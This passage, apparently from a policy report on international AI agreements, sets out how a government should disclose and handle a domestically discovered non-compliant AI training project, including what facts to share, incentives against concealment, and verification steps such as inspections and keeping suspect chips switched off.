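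The government should then tell the other parties how many chips the project used, when it began, roughly how much computation it had performed and where the hardware came from. They also need to know whether the weights left the site and whether any public body gave money or help. The government should offer to let inspectors check these facts. It shouldn't circulate the weights or any new training method, because that could spread the capability the agreement was meant to contain. Other governments also don't need the names of people who turn out to have done nothing wrong.

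Governments that discover a non-compliant project will be tempted to conceal it, because the discovery is embarrassing and rivals may treat it as proof of cheating. Harack and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks as a warning, since states have not consistently shared information during major health emergencies. An agreement could encourage governments to report by counting a prompt report as evidence that the state is keeping its guarantee of conduct, and by penalising only those that conceal a project or fail to act on it.

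If the facts remain unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest that other states first request clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts, and then move on to a focused investigation. In an extreme case, those states could demand that the suspected chips stay switched off until the investigation ends. For a small private project, this would do the home state very little harm, so a refusal would be hard to explain.
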